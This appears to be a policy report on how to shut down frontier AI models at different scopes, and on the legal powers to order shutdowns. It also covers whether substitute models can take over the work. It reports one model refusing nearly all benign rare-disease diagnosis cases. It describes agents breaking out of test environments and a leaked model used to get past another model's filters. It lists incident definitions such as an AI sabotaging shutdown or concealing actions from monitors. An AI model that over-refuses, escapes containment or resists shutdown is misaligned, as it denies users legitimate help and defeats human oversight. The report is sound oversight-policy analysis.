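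*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) classifies twenty ways of monitoring or controlling a model while it runs, using documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business had published by May 2026. Fifteen use technology that a major provider already has in service. The paper rates only whether the technology exists, and a regulator might still find it unreliable.

### From one account to a whole company

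The narrowest shutdown applies to one account, and the provider can start refusing that account's requests as soon as it decides to. Under Anthropic's usage policy, its safeguards team can slow, suspend or end a customer's access. The customer's other work may stop too, depending on how it is set up. A company that runs its fraud screening and a misbehaving experiment through the same account may lose both.

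Slowing an account can be nearly as effective as closing it. Anthropic's lowest paid tier allows 50 requests a minute and its highest allows 4,000, so moving a customer from the highest tier to the lowest cuts its capacity by almost 99%. That would slow a large group of AI agents, though a person typing questions might not notice.

Customers can also switch off some of an agent's capabilities themselves. An agent acts through tools, such as a web browser or a program that edits files, and the customer can take away a tool without closing the account. The customer can also run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions can't affect other systems. Ansari found that OpenAI is the only one of the four vendors that supplies a ready-made sandbox. The others give customers guidance on building one, so how cleanly a customer can stop an agent depends partly on the customer's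 own engineers.

A provider can block accounts only if it knows which ones to block. In a scenario that O'Brien and colleagues describe, a company raises its limit on prompts per hour, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time. Journalists discover that opposition groups are using them to destabilise a small country. Other agents are stealing secrets about computer chips, and nobody knows who is directing them. The company therefore brings back the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services and energy firms. It contacts other customers whose work affects safety to discuss moving them to different systems. The restriction lasts for months, but the customers that most need the model keep their access.

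Switching off a capability affects all users. The provider can turn off web browsing, reduce the amount of text the model can consider at once, block answers on a subject, or retrain the model to avoid the subject. Filters don't remove the model's underlying ability to give dangerous answers. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the usual training method doesn't remove it either, but only steers the model away from those answers.

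All four vendors offer filters, but customers' control over them varies. Anthropic runs its filters on its own servers. Google lets customers adjust the thresholds for several kinds of harmful content, and OpenAI offers a free checking service that customers have to call themselves. A new setting can take effect with the next request, but a new filter takes longer. The one Anthropic trained during the June suspension took up to two and a half weeks.

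Withdrawing a model version is a larger step, and providers normally do it slowly. OpenAI emails customers before it retires a model and gives them time to move. In an emergency, customers lose that time, and software that depends on the model may stop working. O'Brien and colleagues expect a shutdown to hurt customers more than the narrower cuts would, with deaths possible in some industries. They also suggest withdrawing earlier versions when it is unclear whether going back to one would solve the problem, which would remove the substitutes that are easiest to adopt.

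At that point, the provider is stopping a model family. A family includes older versions, copies that customers have fine-tuned (trained further on their own examples) and models that share the suspect model's parameters under another name, as Mythos 5 does with Fable 5. Ansari's definition of an off-switch covers a customer, a model version and the whole platform, but has no step for a family, so a provider would have to withdraw the versions one by one. That could take only hours, but deciding which versions to include could take much longer because engineers would have to work out when the fault first appeared.

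A provider-level shutdown also stops models that nobody suspects of a problem. The company can close its platform, its cloud suppliers can cut it off, or a government can ban the platform's use. A customer whose fallback for Fable 5 is Opus 4.8 loses both at once, so only customers with a substitute from another source could carry on. The vendor procedures that Ansari describes deal with individual customers and models, so it is hard to say how quickly a company could close its whole platform in an orderly way.

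### How cleanly Fable 5 lost a capability

Anthropic meant Fable 5's classifiers to make a narrow cut, with Opus 4.8 answering only the flagged requests.

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested Fable 5 on eight sets of medical questions. The researchers gave the same questions to Opus 4.8, the older Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, scored the answers against fixed keys and counted refusals separately from mistakes. Each case in one set, RareBench, lists a patient's symptoms and asks for the ten most likely rare diseases. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases, while the other three models refused none. Fable 5 also refused 17.4% of a set of questions in the style of American medical licensing exams and 41.5% of a set about images of diseased tissue.

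Very little of this material looks dangerous. Many of the refused cases described children with inherited metabolic disorders such as phenylketonuria. When Okonkwo and colleagues resent the 1,115 refused cases in plainer wording, Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of them. Difficulty doesn't explain the refusals either. Fable 5 was right on 96.6% of the licensing questions it answered, and most of the questions it missed, usually by refusing, were answered correctly by all three other models.

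Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions could still be right, because it is an average over all users. The share could be much higher for a clinic that asks only about rare diseases, and losing one capability would be almost the same for that clinic as losing the model.

Okonkwo and colleagues couldn't tell whether the biology classifier or another safeguard had caused the refusals. In its developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic acknowledges that beneficial life sciences research can trigger the biology classifier. Yet it reported in September that it measured few false alarms in that category, and it charges customers for refusals in that category to discourage repeated attempts to get around the safeguards. The classifier may have improved since the test. False alarms may also be rare overall but common in a few kinds of work.

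Okonkwo and colleagues found no sign of rerouting, probably because they tested the API in its default setting. Fable 5 refused 1,945 questions across the eight sets, and each time the API named Fable 5, not Opus 4.8, as the model that had responded. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that rerouting was automatic in Anthropic's own apps, but developers who used the API got a refusal unless they had turned the fallback on. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* shows that they already had to request it at launch. Okonkwo and colleagues took their result as evidence that the fallback in Anthropic's release documents wasn't operating, but their description of the method doesn't mention requesting it, so the result doesn't show that the fallback was broken.

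Opus 4.8 was available, and when the researchers gave it the RareBench cases directly, it included the correct disease among its ten suggestions 56.8% of the time. The default still matters, because a developer who hadn't set up the fallback would have received no diagnosis. Anthropic has kept this arrangement for later models, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

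Even with the fallback on, the customer gets the original refusal if Opus 4.8 is overloaded or the customer has used up its allowance for that model. Anthropic therefore tells developers to arrange enough capacity on the substitute for the refusals they expect. Some categories have no recommended substitute. After a switch, later requests in the same conversation normally go straight to the substitute for about an hour, so Fable 5 doesn't answer harmless follow-up questions either.

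The feature also wouldn't have helped much in the June suspension, because only a classifier's refusal triggers it. If the requested model is overloaded or returns a server error, the customer receives the error. A request for a model that Anthropic has withdrawn would presumably fail too, even if the developer had named Opus 4.8 as the fallback. A customer that wants protection against losing the whole model has to write its own fallback rule.

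Users also need to know when a capability has been cut. Anthropic originally planned to make Fable 5 less effective at helping users develop rival AI models, without telling those users. The software developer Simon Willison describes a "huge outcry", after which Anthropic apologised and made the restrictions visible. Users can still miss a visible switch to another model. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded in a separate log that Opus 4.8 had answered instead, so researchers testing Fable 5 had to search the log to find out which model they had tested.

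All this concerns misuse, where responders know which subjects worry them. If the model were misaligned, it could misbehave in accounting or software maintenance as easily as in biology, so responders wouldn't know which capability to remove and would probably have to stop the whole model.

### Models that nobody can recall

O'Brien and colleagues limit their proposals to models that a company still controls, and consider the same restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open-source models.

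Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, every download is a complete copy that can run without contacting the developer. The developer can delete its own copy, change the licence for future users and ask websites to take the file down. None of this stops someone who already has the file and a suitable computer from running the model, and the developer usually has no list of these people.

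When people run an open-weight model through a cloud company, the company can still close their accounts or filter the model's answers. Ansari notes that such outside controls can work even after fine-tuning, while safeguards inside the model may not. A private machine has no such intermediary, so Ansari looks to controls on the chips instead.

In the paper, Ansari rates thirteen of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a user with few resources. None is rated adequate, and seventeen are rated inadequate, against an organisation that has the resources of a state and runs the model itself. Most of the mechanisms need the cooperation of whoever operates the computers.

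A leak has the same effect as publication, and it can also make other models unsafe. In a second scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, someone leaks a powerful model, and people use it to write prompts that get past the filters on another company's model. That model then gives out dangerous information, including a process for making airborne rabies. Its provider considers keeping access for approved customers but decides against it because attackers could use the leaked model to break into their accounts. It withdraws its model from everyone and moves customers whose work affects safety to weaker systems or human operators. Companies and regulators then discuss whether to withdraw other models too. Nobody can recall the leaked model, so they can only shut down models that someone still controls.

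### The power behind the June order

Anthropic had the technical means to withdraw Fable 5, but the government made the decision. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the Commerce Department probably relied on the Export Administration Regulations. These let it send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for an export, without the public consultation a new rule would normally need. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. In June, the government enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model for the first time.

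This made the order fast but poorly targeted. Export controls depend on what crosses a border and who receives it. If the order had covered only Fable 5's parameters, ordinary users would have noticed nothing, because the parameters stay on Anthropic's servers. But such an order would still have shut out many of Anthropic's foreign employees, including researchers who might have been needed to fix the problem.

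Rozenshtein thinks the regulations might also cover dangerous outputs, such as help with a cyberattack. An order limited to those would have resembled switching off one capability. Banning all foreign use is harder to justify, since export controls haven't traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January, the House passed a bill to extend the controls to some remote access. The government could argue that a total ban was necessary because Anthropic's filters didn't work, but the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

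Rozenshtein also criticises the order as "standardless". The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cybersecurity abilities. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to remove Anthropic earlier in the year. Anthropic could reasonably wonder whether the order was about the model or the company.

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave the government's side. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak could help make a cyberweapon work, and that the order was a last resort after Anthropic refused to act. If he is right about the danger, the government had a good reason to act. But he didn't say how much danger would lead to an order against another company, or what evidence the government would need.

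The dispute was more about how the government should use such a power than whether it should have it. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should set standards and define a process.

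### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the US House in July 2026, contains one such process. It would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from providing them. The Secretary of Homeland Security would enforce it and could update those definitions.

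The central term is a "covered incident". Any of the following counts if it happens outside structured testing:

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Conduct by the system that its developer or operator didn't intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
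- A loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Examples include changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own parameters without permission.

The June jailbreak would probably not have qualified, since researchers found it in testing and nobody had reported damage on that scale. The exclusion for testing could also cause disputes. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and attacked outside websites and companies, and it isn't clear whether such attacks happened "outside" testing.

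The bill would require companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a system from answering, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the system down. They would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

The Secretary must also consider requiring a graduated set of measures for use when there is evidence of a credible risk. A company could slow the system, disable one of its capabilities, suspend it or shut it down. It could also move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version, which is the bill's form of safe fallback. The Secretary must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and could leave the measures out of the final rule.

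Once the Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred, the government can issue an emergency order requiring the company to take proportionate action. Emergency orders have a separate list of what this action "may include", which covers any of the four abilities that companies must maintain but not moving customers to a backup or disabling one capability. That wording probably leaves room for other measures. But the order would bind the AI company and not an ordinary customer such as a hospital, so it couldn't ensure that the customer was ready to switch.

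A bigger weakness is that the government can't issue an emergency order until there is an incident, whereas the graduated measures require only a credible risk. If the payments company's fraud model had a 15% chance of being dangerous, the company would have good reason to stop it, but the government couldn't issue an order on that ground alone. Concealment and interference with a shutdown count as incidents even before anyone is hurt, but someone has to detect them first, which is hard if the system conceals its actions well.

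After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's parameters and tell users how the order might affect them, as far as practicable. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

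The bill went to committee when it was introduced, and there is no sign that it has become law. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) still criticized the federal government for failing to create "any form of meaningful AI oversight".

### California and the European Union

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required the largest AI developers to build a kill switch. In 2025, he signed a weaker law that requires them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. After the attacks by AI agents in 2026, he asked state agencies to reconsider a kill switch, and they published their recommendations in November.

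Under a California proposal, state officials could order a developer to stop a model if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's emergency services office would then investigate what had happened.

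CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the kill switch as a power for cases where a company refuses to contain its system. Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate in advance that they can shut down their models. A demonstration might reveal a problem like Anthropic's in June, when it could not reliably cut off only the users named in the order.

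The proposal would let officials act before an incident and require them to choose the narrowest shutdown that worked, which addresses two weaknesses in the federal bill. That requirement should favour targeted shutdowns, but officials would have to judge whether a narrower one would work. Blocking one capability is less restrictive than withdrawing a model, which is less restrictive than withdrawing its whole family. If officials don't know whether older versions share the fault, they can't be sure that the narrower shutdown removes the threat. Someone would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, possibly within hours and with the developer arguing for the narrower option.

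None of this is binding. The legislature would have to pass a law, and its members weren't due back in Sacramento until 7 December.

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also ask the provider to comply with its legal duties or to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has identified. The Act calls these requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

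Article 93 therefore lets the Commission cut off one model without affecting the provider's others. It is less suited to an emergency that requires action within hours, because the Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and can accept binding commitments to reduce the risk instead of demanding a withdrawal. The article does not specify what customers should use in the meantime, and a recall would not work for an open-weight model.

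### The switch as a target

A switch that lets responders stop a model quickly could let an attacker do the same. A criminal might steal an administrator's password, bribe an employee or forge a government order. The attacker could do more damage if more people depended on the model. If hospitals and banks relied on it, a hostile state might prefer switching it off to attacking each of them separately.

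Supporters of shutdown powers can answer that providers of hosted models already have this switch, because they need to close accounts and retire old models. A law that requires them to keep it adds little new risk and might lead them to protect it better, for example by having two people approve a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act's requirement to preserve a model's parameters would also make it easier to restore the model after a mistaken order.

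This answer is weaker for switches that don't exist yet. If a government required remote kill switches in chips or in customers' own copies of a model, it would create a way to attack computers that outsiders currently can't turn off. A direct connection from a government office to a provider's controls would create a similar risk. It is slower for the government to send an order that the provider's staff check and carry out, but the staff then have a chance to notice a forgery.

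Narrow switches also limit the damage an attacker can do. An attacker who took over one customer's account could stop only that customer's service, while one who took over the whole platform could stop everyone's. Substitutes reduce the damage in both cases, unless the attacker can use the same password to switch them off too.

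## Whether a substitute does the same work

The changeover would cost the payments company $5 million if the second model screened payments about as well as the first. Suppose instead that the second model blocks so many honest customers that the company loses another $15 million before engineers can adjust it (these figures are also invented). Stopping the suspect model now costs $20 million, and the threshold for stopping it rises from 1% to 4%. The company therefore keeps the model running in March, when the probability of danger is 3%, and stops it only in April.

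The disruption from a targeted shutdown therefore depends heavily on interchangeability, or how well one AI service can replace another in a given task without loss or rework. The June suspension gave researchers a rare chance to measure it.

### Developers who lost Fable 5

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. All of them had used Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension. Programmers on GitHub propose a change as a "pull request", which someone with permission can merge into the project. Anthropic's Claude Code can add a line crediting the model that helped, and Hua used these lines to see which developers had used which models.

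A before-and-after comparison could mislead, because a holiday might slow everyone down in the same weeks. Hua used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the affected group. For example, if the Fable 5 users' merge rate fell from 94% to 91% while the comparison group's fell from 93% to 92%, the estimated effect of losing Fable 5 would be a drop of two percentage points. The design assumes the two groups would have changed equally if nobody had lost the model.

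The comparison group was 8,908 developers whose pull requests named Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Hua fitted this equation to both groups' pull requests:

Y = αᵢ + γₜ + β₀P0 + β₁P1 + β₃P3 + ε

Y is 1 if a pull request that developer i opened on day t merged within seven days, and 0 if it didn't. The term αᵢ accounts for lasting differences between developers, γₜ accounts for whatever affected everyone on that day, and ε is the remaining variation. P0, P1 and P3 mark the Fable 5 users' pull requests before the model's release, during its first three days and after its return. The suspension is the baseline period, so the effect of having Fable 5 is the average of β₁ and β₃.

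The developers switched models almost completely. Of their pull requests that credited Claude, 82.3% named Fable 5 while it was available. During the suspension, 0.9% named Fable 5 and 74.6% named Opus 4.8. Yet access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by only 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect could be zero. The number of daily pull requests didn't fall either. It was 4.8 before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards, although Hua had no reliable comparison group for these counts.

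Fable 5 had scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real programming problems, against 69.2% for Opus 4.8. Hua also studied 1,208 developers who switched models during five ordinary Claude upgrades in 2026. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +0.2. Because these developers chose to upgrade, this comparison is less clean than the one based on the suspension, but its estimate is more precise and also shows no gain from the newer model.

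Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give AI agents work that the older model could already do. If so, a substitute only needs to handle the work people give it, even if it can't match the suspect model on the hardest problems. That is encouraging for targeted shutdown, at least until people start giving agents harder work.

### Why the result is weaker than it looks

These developers had used Fable 5 for only three days, too short to come to depend on it. Hua also left out the weekend after the cut-off, because pull requests from those days might contain code written with the old model. This makes the comparison of the two models cleaner, but it leaves out the days when switching should have been most disruptive.

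Opus 4.8 was also an unusually easy substitute because it came from the same provider and worked in the same tool, under the same account. Responders who stopped all of Anthropic's models, or who suspected that Opus 4.8 shared the fault, would have had to move the developers to a less familiar substitute.

The merge rate is also a rough measure of work. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers merged their own code in 95% of those that went through, and 90% of the sample had no approval from any other account. A merge therefore shows that the developer was satisfied with the code, but not that the code was good or how long the developer spent correcting it. If a developer needed an extra hour to repair Opus 4.8's work before merging it, the pull request would still count as a success.

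There was also little room for improvement, because 92.7% of the group's pull requests already merged within a week before Fable 5's release. During the suspension, about 8% didn't. If the effect were 4.3 points, the top of Hua's interval, Fable 5 would have prevented roughly half of those failures, and the study can't rule out an effect that large. The share merged within an hour had more room to change and didn't, but that interval runs from −5.8 to +5.8 points.

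During the suspension, only about 7% of the developers' pull requests credited Claude, down from 16.5% in the three days before it. Some developers may have moved work to other companies' tools, but Hua's data don't show which tool, if any, produced the other pull requests. When Hua repeated the analysis on every pull request, credited or not, the merge-rate estimate was +0.5 points. Giving each developer equal weight in that larger sample raised it to +3.6 points, the only merge-rate estimate that was statistically significant.

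After access returned, only 26.9% of the credited pull requests named Fable 5. Another 33.7% credited Claude without naming a model, mostly because of one developer's custom wording, and leaving those out raises Fable 5's share to about 41%. Anthropic also capped subscribers' use of Fable 5 until 7 July and released a new model, Sonnet 5, the day before access returned. The low share probably reflects some mixture of the cap, interest in the new model, and users not having missed Fable 5.

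Gartner's *First Take*, a note the consultancy wrote for company technology chiefs after the suspension, is much gloomier. It warns that going back to an earlier model from the same provider is "rarely sufficient to sustain critical workflows". Gartner shows no data for this and sells advice on such problems. But its warning is about systems in which several models work together, whereas Hua's evidence comes from individual programmers, so they could both be right.

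Studies of Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT compare having AI with having none, so they don't test whether one model can replace another. The ban was closer to a small-scale shutdown of all AI, at a time when few people relied on it. One study that Hua cites compared GitHub users in Italy with users in other European countries and found that the overall output of experienced developers did not change. The case for targeted shutdown needs evidence that losing one model hurts less than losing all of them. If experienced developers' measured output barely changes even when they lose the whole service, the Fable 5 result of no change during the June suspension can't show that Opus 4.8 prevented a drop.

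### A replacement that reached different decisions

Developers check the code a model writes before they use it, which may hide many differences between models. Those differences are easier to see when a model's answer is itself the decision.

Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, examined a task in which a model approves or declines each of 50 cases. Groq, a company that runs open-weight models for its customers, had recommended OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B as a replacement for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Llama approved 23 cases (46%), and GPT-OSS approved 6 (12%). The two models disagreed on 19 cases, and in 18 of those Llama approved the case and GPT-OSS declined it.

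Random variation can't explain a gap of this size. Siddiqui ran each model three times on each case, at the setting that makes its answers most repeatable. The decision varied between runs in only two of the 100 combinations of model and case in each family of models.

The comparison has other problems. Ku and Siddiqui made it after the fact, from answers that Siddiqui had collected for a different purpose. The models' settings also differed. GPT-OSS ran at low reasoning effort and could write up to 900 tokens (pieces of words) per answer, while Llama had no reasoning setting and was limited to 120 tokens. With 50 cases, the 95% interval for the reversal rate runs from 26% to 52%. Ku and Siddiqui claim only a "narrow substitution warning" that customers can't assume the recommended replacement will behave like the original on this task. The figures also measure disagreement, not error, so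 the stricter model may have been right.

That would be little help to a customer who had to switch overnight. If the payments company's approvals fell by three-quarters, shops would notice within the hour, whichever model had the better judgement. A smaller shift might go unnoticed for weeks. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) calls this silent degradation. The model keeps replying on time and in the right format while its answers get worse, so software that checks only whether the service is running reports no fault.

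A replacement from the same developer may also disagree with the original model. OpenAI released GPT-OSS 120B and the smaller GPT-OSS 20B on the same day, and the two disagreed on 15 of the 50 cases.

### Removing Anthropic from the US government

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using all of Anthropic's products, so they could not fall back on an older Claude model. Agencies that relied on the company's technology got six months to phase it out, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*.

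Several civilian agencies stopped using Anthropic's products within days. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reports that about 100 Treasury engineers had been using them for coding. A spokesman said the engineers had moved "easily" to tools from OpenAI and Google and were trying xAI's Grok. The Office of Personnel Management expected no effect on its work because it had barely started using Claude.

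The State Department could change the model behind StateChat, its internal chatbot, because it had designed StateChat to work with several. Thousands of staff used the chatbot to summarise, draft and translate. StateChat would use OpenAI's GPT-4.1 "for now", according to a memo quoted in NDTV Profit's *US State Department Turns To OpenAI Chatbot As Federal Agencies Retreat*. The department kept the service running but probably accepted a weaker model, since The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* describes GPT-4.1 as outdated.

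Other agencies were less prepared. NASA had one chatbot in a pilot and another planned, both using Claude, and FedScoop could find no clear alternative for either. The Department of Health and Human Services had given Claude to all its staff in December. The department switched off their access immediately, then told its divisions to work out which of their systems depended on Anthropic and what might replace it. Switching off a system before looking for a replacement is reasonable for a chatbot, but it would be dangerous for a system that dispensed medicine.

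An agency can also depend on a model that it never bought. The Department of Veterans Affairs used a product from Andesite AI to review possible cyberattacks, and the product accessed Claude through Amazon's cloud. FedScoop checked 20 agencies' public lists of AI uses and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. The Treasury's list didn't mention Claude, even though Treasury engineers were using it.

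The Pentagon took much longer. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir runs to organise intelligence and identify targets. Three weeks after the order, Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026) noted that the military was adopting Maven more widely even though Maven still used Claude.

The six months ran out in late August. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said about 90% of the classified work had been moved, according to Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. An appeals court upheld the Pentagon's ban on 25 September, and the Pentagon announced only afterwards that it had completely stopped using Anthropic's AI, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The Pentagon therefore took at least seven months to remove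 one supplier.

Accounts of the move conflict. Michael said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that people who had worked with the Pentagon told the BBC that Claude was still in use a week before the final announcement, including in operations against Iran. Several described it as embedded in Maven. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, took the delay as a sign that these systems are "not just plug and play".

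The officials and companies responsible for the change say it went well. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT models better than Claude and found Grok much faster. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Sankar also credited the ability to switch models with driving Palantir's commercial growth, so he had a reason to make the switch sound easy.

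An unnamed official told Vincent that a personal Claude subscription at home let them do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. Much of that gap came from the Pentagon's general AI platform rather than the model. The platform offered no API, so even with a good substitute model, the official couldn't build agents on it or connect it to an inbox.

None of these accounts measures the quality of the work before and after the switch. The seven months also may not show how fast the Pentagon could have moved. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after the order, which gave commanders a strong reason to keep a tool they knew. The dispute was about contract terms. If officials had instead believed that Claude was sabotaging their work, they might have removed it much sooner and accepted the disruption.

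The civilian removal may not have lasted. On 27 August, a federal judge in California sided with Anthropic against the broader restrictions. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) reports that in September the company extended its discounted offer to federal agencies until 31 October. Agencies that managed without Claude for half a year have shown that they could cope with a temporary shutdown of that length, but not that they could cope indefinitely.

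### What makes switching slow

Changing the model's name in a request takes seconds. Most of the delay comes from everything around it.

Prompts are one reason a substitute may not do the same work. A company's instructions to a model often run to many pages, and its engineers have revised them by trial and error until that model behaved as they wanted. Another model may respond differently to the same instructions. It might refuse a request that the first accepted, or add a friendly sentence to an answer where the company's software is written to accept only a single number.

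Tools take more work to move to a substitute. An agent that looks up a customer's account and issues a refund needs a connection to both systems, and providers differ in how they describe such connections to a model. The provider may also supply some services, such as web search or a place to run code, which become unavailable when it is switched off. The Pentagon official's complaint shows how much a user can lose when the new platform lacks them.

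Stored context includes earlier conversations, uploaded documents and notes the model has kept about a project. When the Department of Health and Human Services disabled Claude, it told staff it would preserve their history. But before the next model can use a saved conversation, someone has to export it, convert it and check that no confidential material is going to a company that shouldn't have it.

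The customer then has to check that the substitute does the work acceptably. The easiest way is to give both models the same cases and compare the results, but after a shutdown nobody can send the old model new cases. Companies that must explain past decisions have a related problem. Ku and Siddiqui point out that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep certain documents for ten years, but doesn't require them to keep the model itself available. A lender could still show what the model decided about an applicant, but it couldn't test whether a higher income would have changed the answer.

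Regulated firms also need approvals. In *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, Hudson (2026), who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, describes the checks a new model must pass before a bank can test it on internal data. These include a security assessment, an investigation of the supplier, data-handling agreements and access controls. Many models come from companies with which the bank has no contract. Hudson presents these obstacles as a reason to use public test results for the first round of screening.

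Most of these jobs can be done before an emergency. A bank could switch in hours if it has already approved a second supplier, converted its prompts and compared the models' decisions. Starting after the shutdown might take it months.

### Choosing and testing a fallback

The first job is to draw up a list of candidates. Hudson proposes ranking them by how much performance the bank would lose. The method takes 452 public benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), matches them to kinds of work, such as processing information, and uses those to score 288 models in 38 areas of banking. Models compete in pairs on each benchmark, and the higher scorer gains rating points from the lower one, as in chess. Hudson then converts the ratings for each kind of work to a common scale:

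score = 50 + 10 × (R − R̄) / σ

R is the model's rating, R̄ is the average rating and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings spread. An average model scores 50. A model's score for an area of banking is its average score across the kinds of work involved. For each model in use, the bank would look for the next-highest scorer from a different provider in the relevant area. Switching to a fallback that scores two points lower would be a modest loss, and a ten-point drop would be serious. If no other provider's model comes close, the bank should report that dependency as a risk.

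The gap measures lost performance less directly than it appears to, because a model that wins a benchmark by 0.1 points gets the same credit as one that wins by 20. Public tests of compliance work are scarce, so the scores for it rely on more general tests. The other studies also show that benchmarks can mislead in both directions. An 11-point lead on a coding test made no clear difference to merged work, while a replacement that the host recommended reversed more than a third of decisions. Hudson uses the ranking to produce a shortlist and expects the bank to test those models on its own task.

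To test a substitute, the customer could keep a file of past cases, including rare and difficult ones, and give them to both models. It should first run each model several times on the same cases to see how often its answers change. Then it can count the cases where the substitute reverses the old model's decision and note the direction, since 18 approvals turning into refusals is a different problem from nine changes each way. People should judge the disputed cases, and matching the old model's answers proves little if that model is under suspicion.

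Fifty cases are enough to reveal a large difference between two models but not to measure it precisely. If the models disagree on 38% of cases, a sample of 50 gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, while a sample of 1,000 reduces it to about 3.

A common interface, such as the software layer that Wei and Shu propose for military systems, makes the switch itself easier. StateChat seems to have worked in a similar way, and Shelby recommends one for banks. But to keep every model replaceable, the customer may have to avoid features that only one provider offers, and these could be the reason it chose that provider. An interface also standardises only the format of a model's answers, not the judgement behind them, so it would have delivered GPT-OSS's refusals in the same format as Llama's approvals.

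The last step is to rehearse the switch. The customer might send the substitute 1% of its live work, then 10%, then everything for a day, while it can still switch back. A full day could reveal problems that a file of old cases misses, such as a report that fails overnight or an employee who doesn't know whom to call. The customer should also decide beforehand what would trigger the switch. Shelby recommends setting a minimum level of correctness as well as a maximum length of outage, so that a model counts as having failed if its accuracy falls below the minimum, even if it is still running.

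Providers retire models often, so this work has to be repeated. Siddiqui counted 22 retirements at three providers and found a median of about 16 months between release and retirement, a count that Ku and Siddiqui rechecked. A fallback that a customer approved last year may itself be close to retirement. An open-weight model on the customer's own computers avoids this problem, but the customer then has to maintain it.

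### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

In many plans, staff take over as a last resort if the AI fails. Shelby argues that a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control". Human oversight counts only if the firm employs enough people who can still do the work without AI and who practise often enough to stay good at it. Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" if the firm has let the old process decay.

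Shelby sorts AI dependencies into three classes. A dependency is substitutable if the firm could switch to another model or provider with acceptable time and effort. It is degradable if the service could continue in a reduced form, for example with manual checks or fixed rules. It is irreducible if stopping the AI stops the service.

A firm's dependency can move from one class to another without the firm noticing. In one of Shelby's examples, a chatbot answers customers' first questions, and the dependency is degradable because a staffed call centre could handle the work if the chatbot failed. But if the chatbot works well, the firm may be tempted to shrink the call centre until the remaining staff could no longer cope. In another example, a firm replaces the fixed rules that monitored its payments with an AI model and then scraps the rules. Unless the firm has kept some other path, the dependency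 is irreducible, even if its official register lists it differently.

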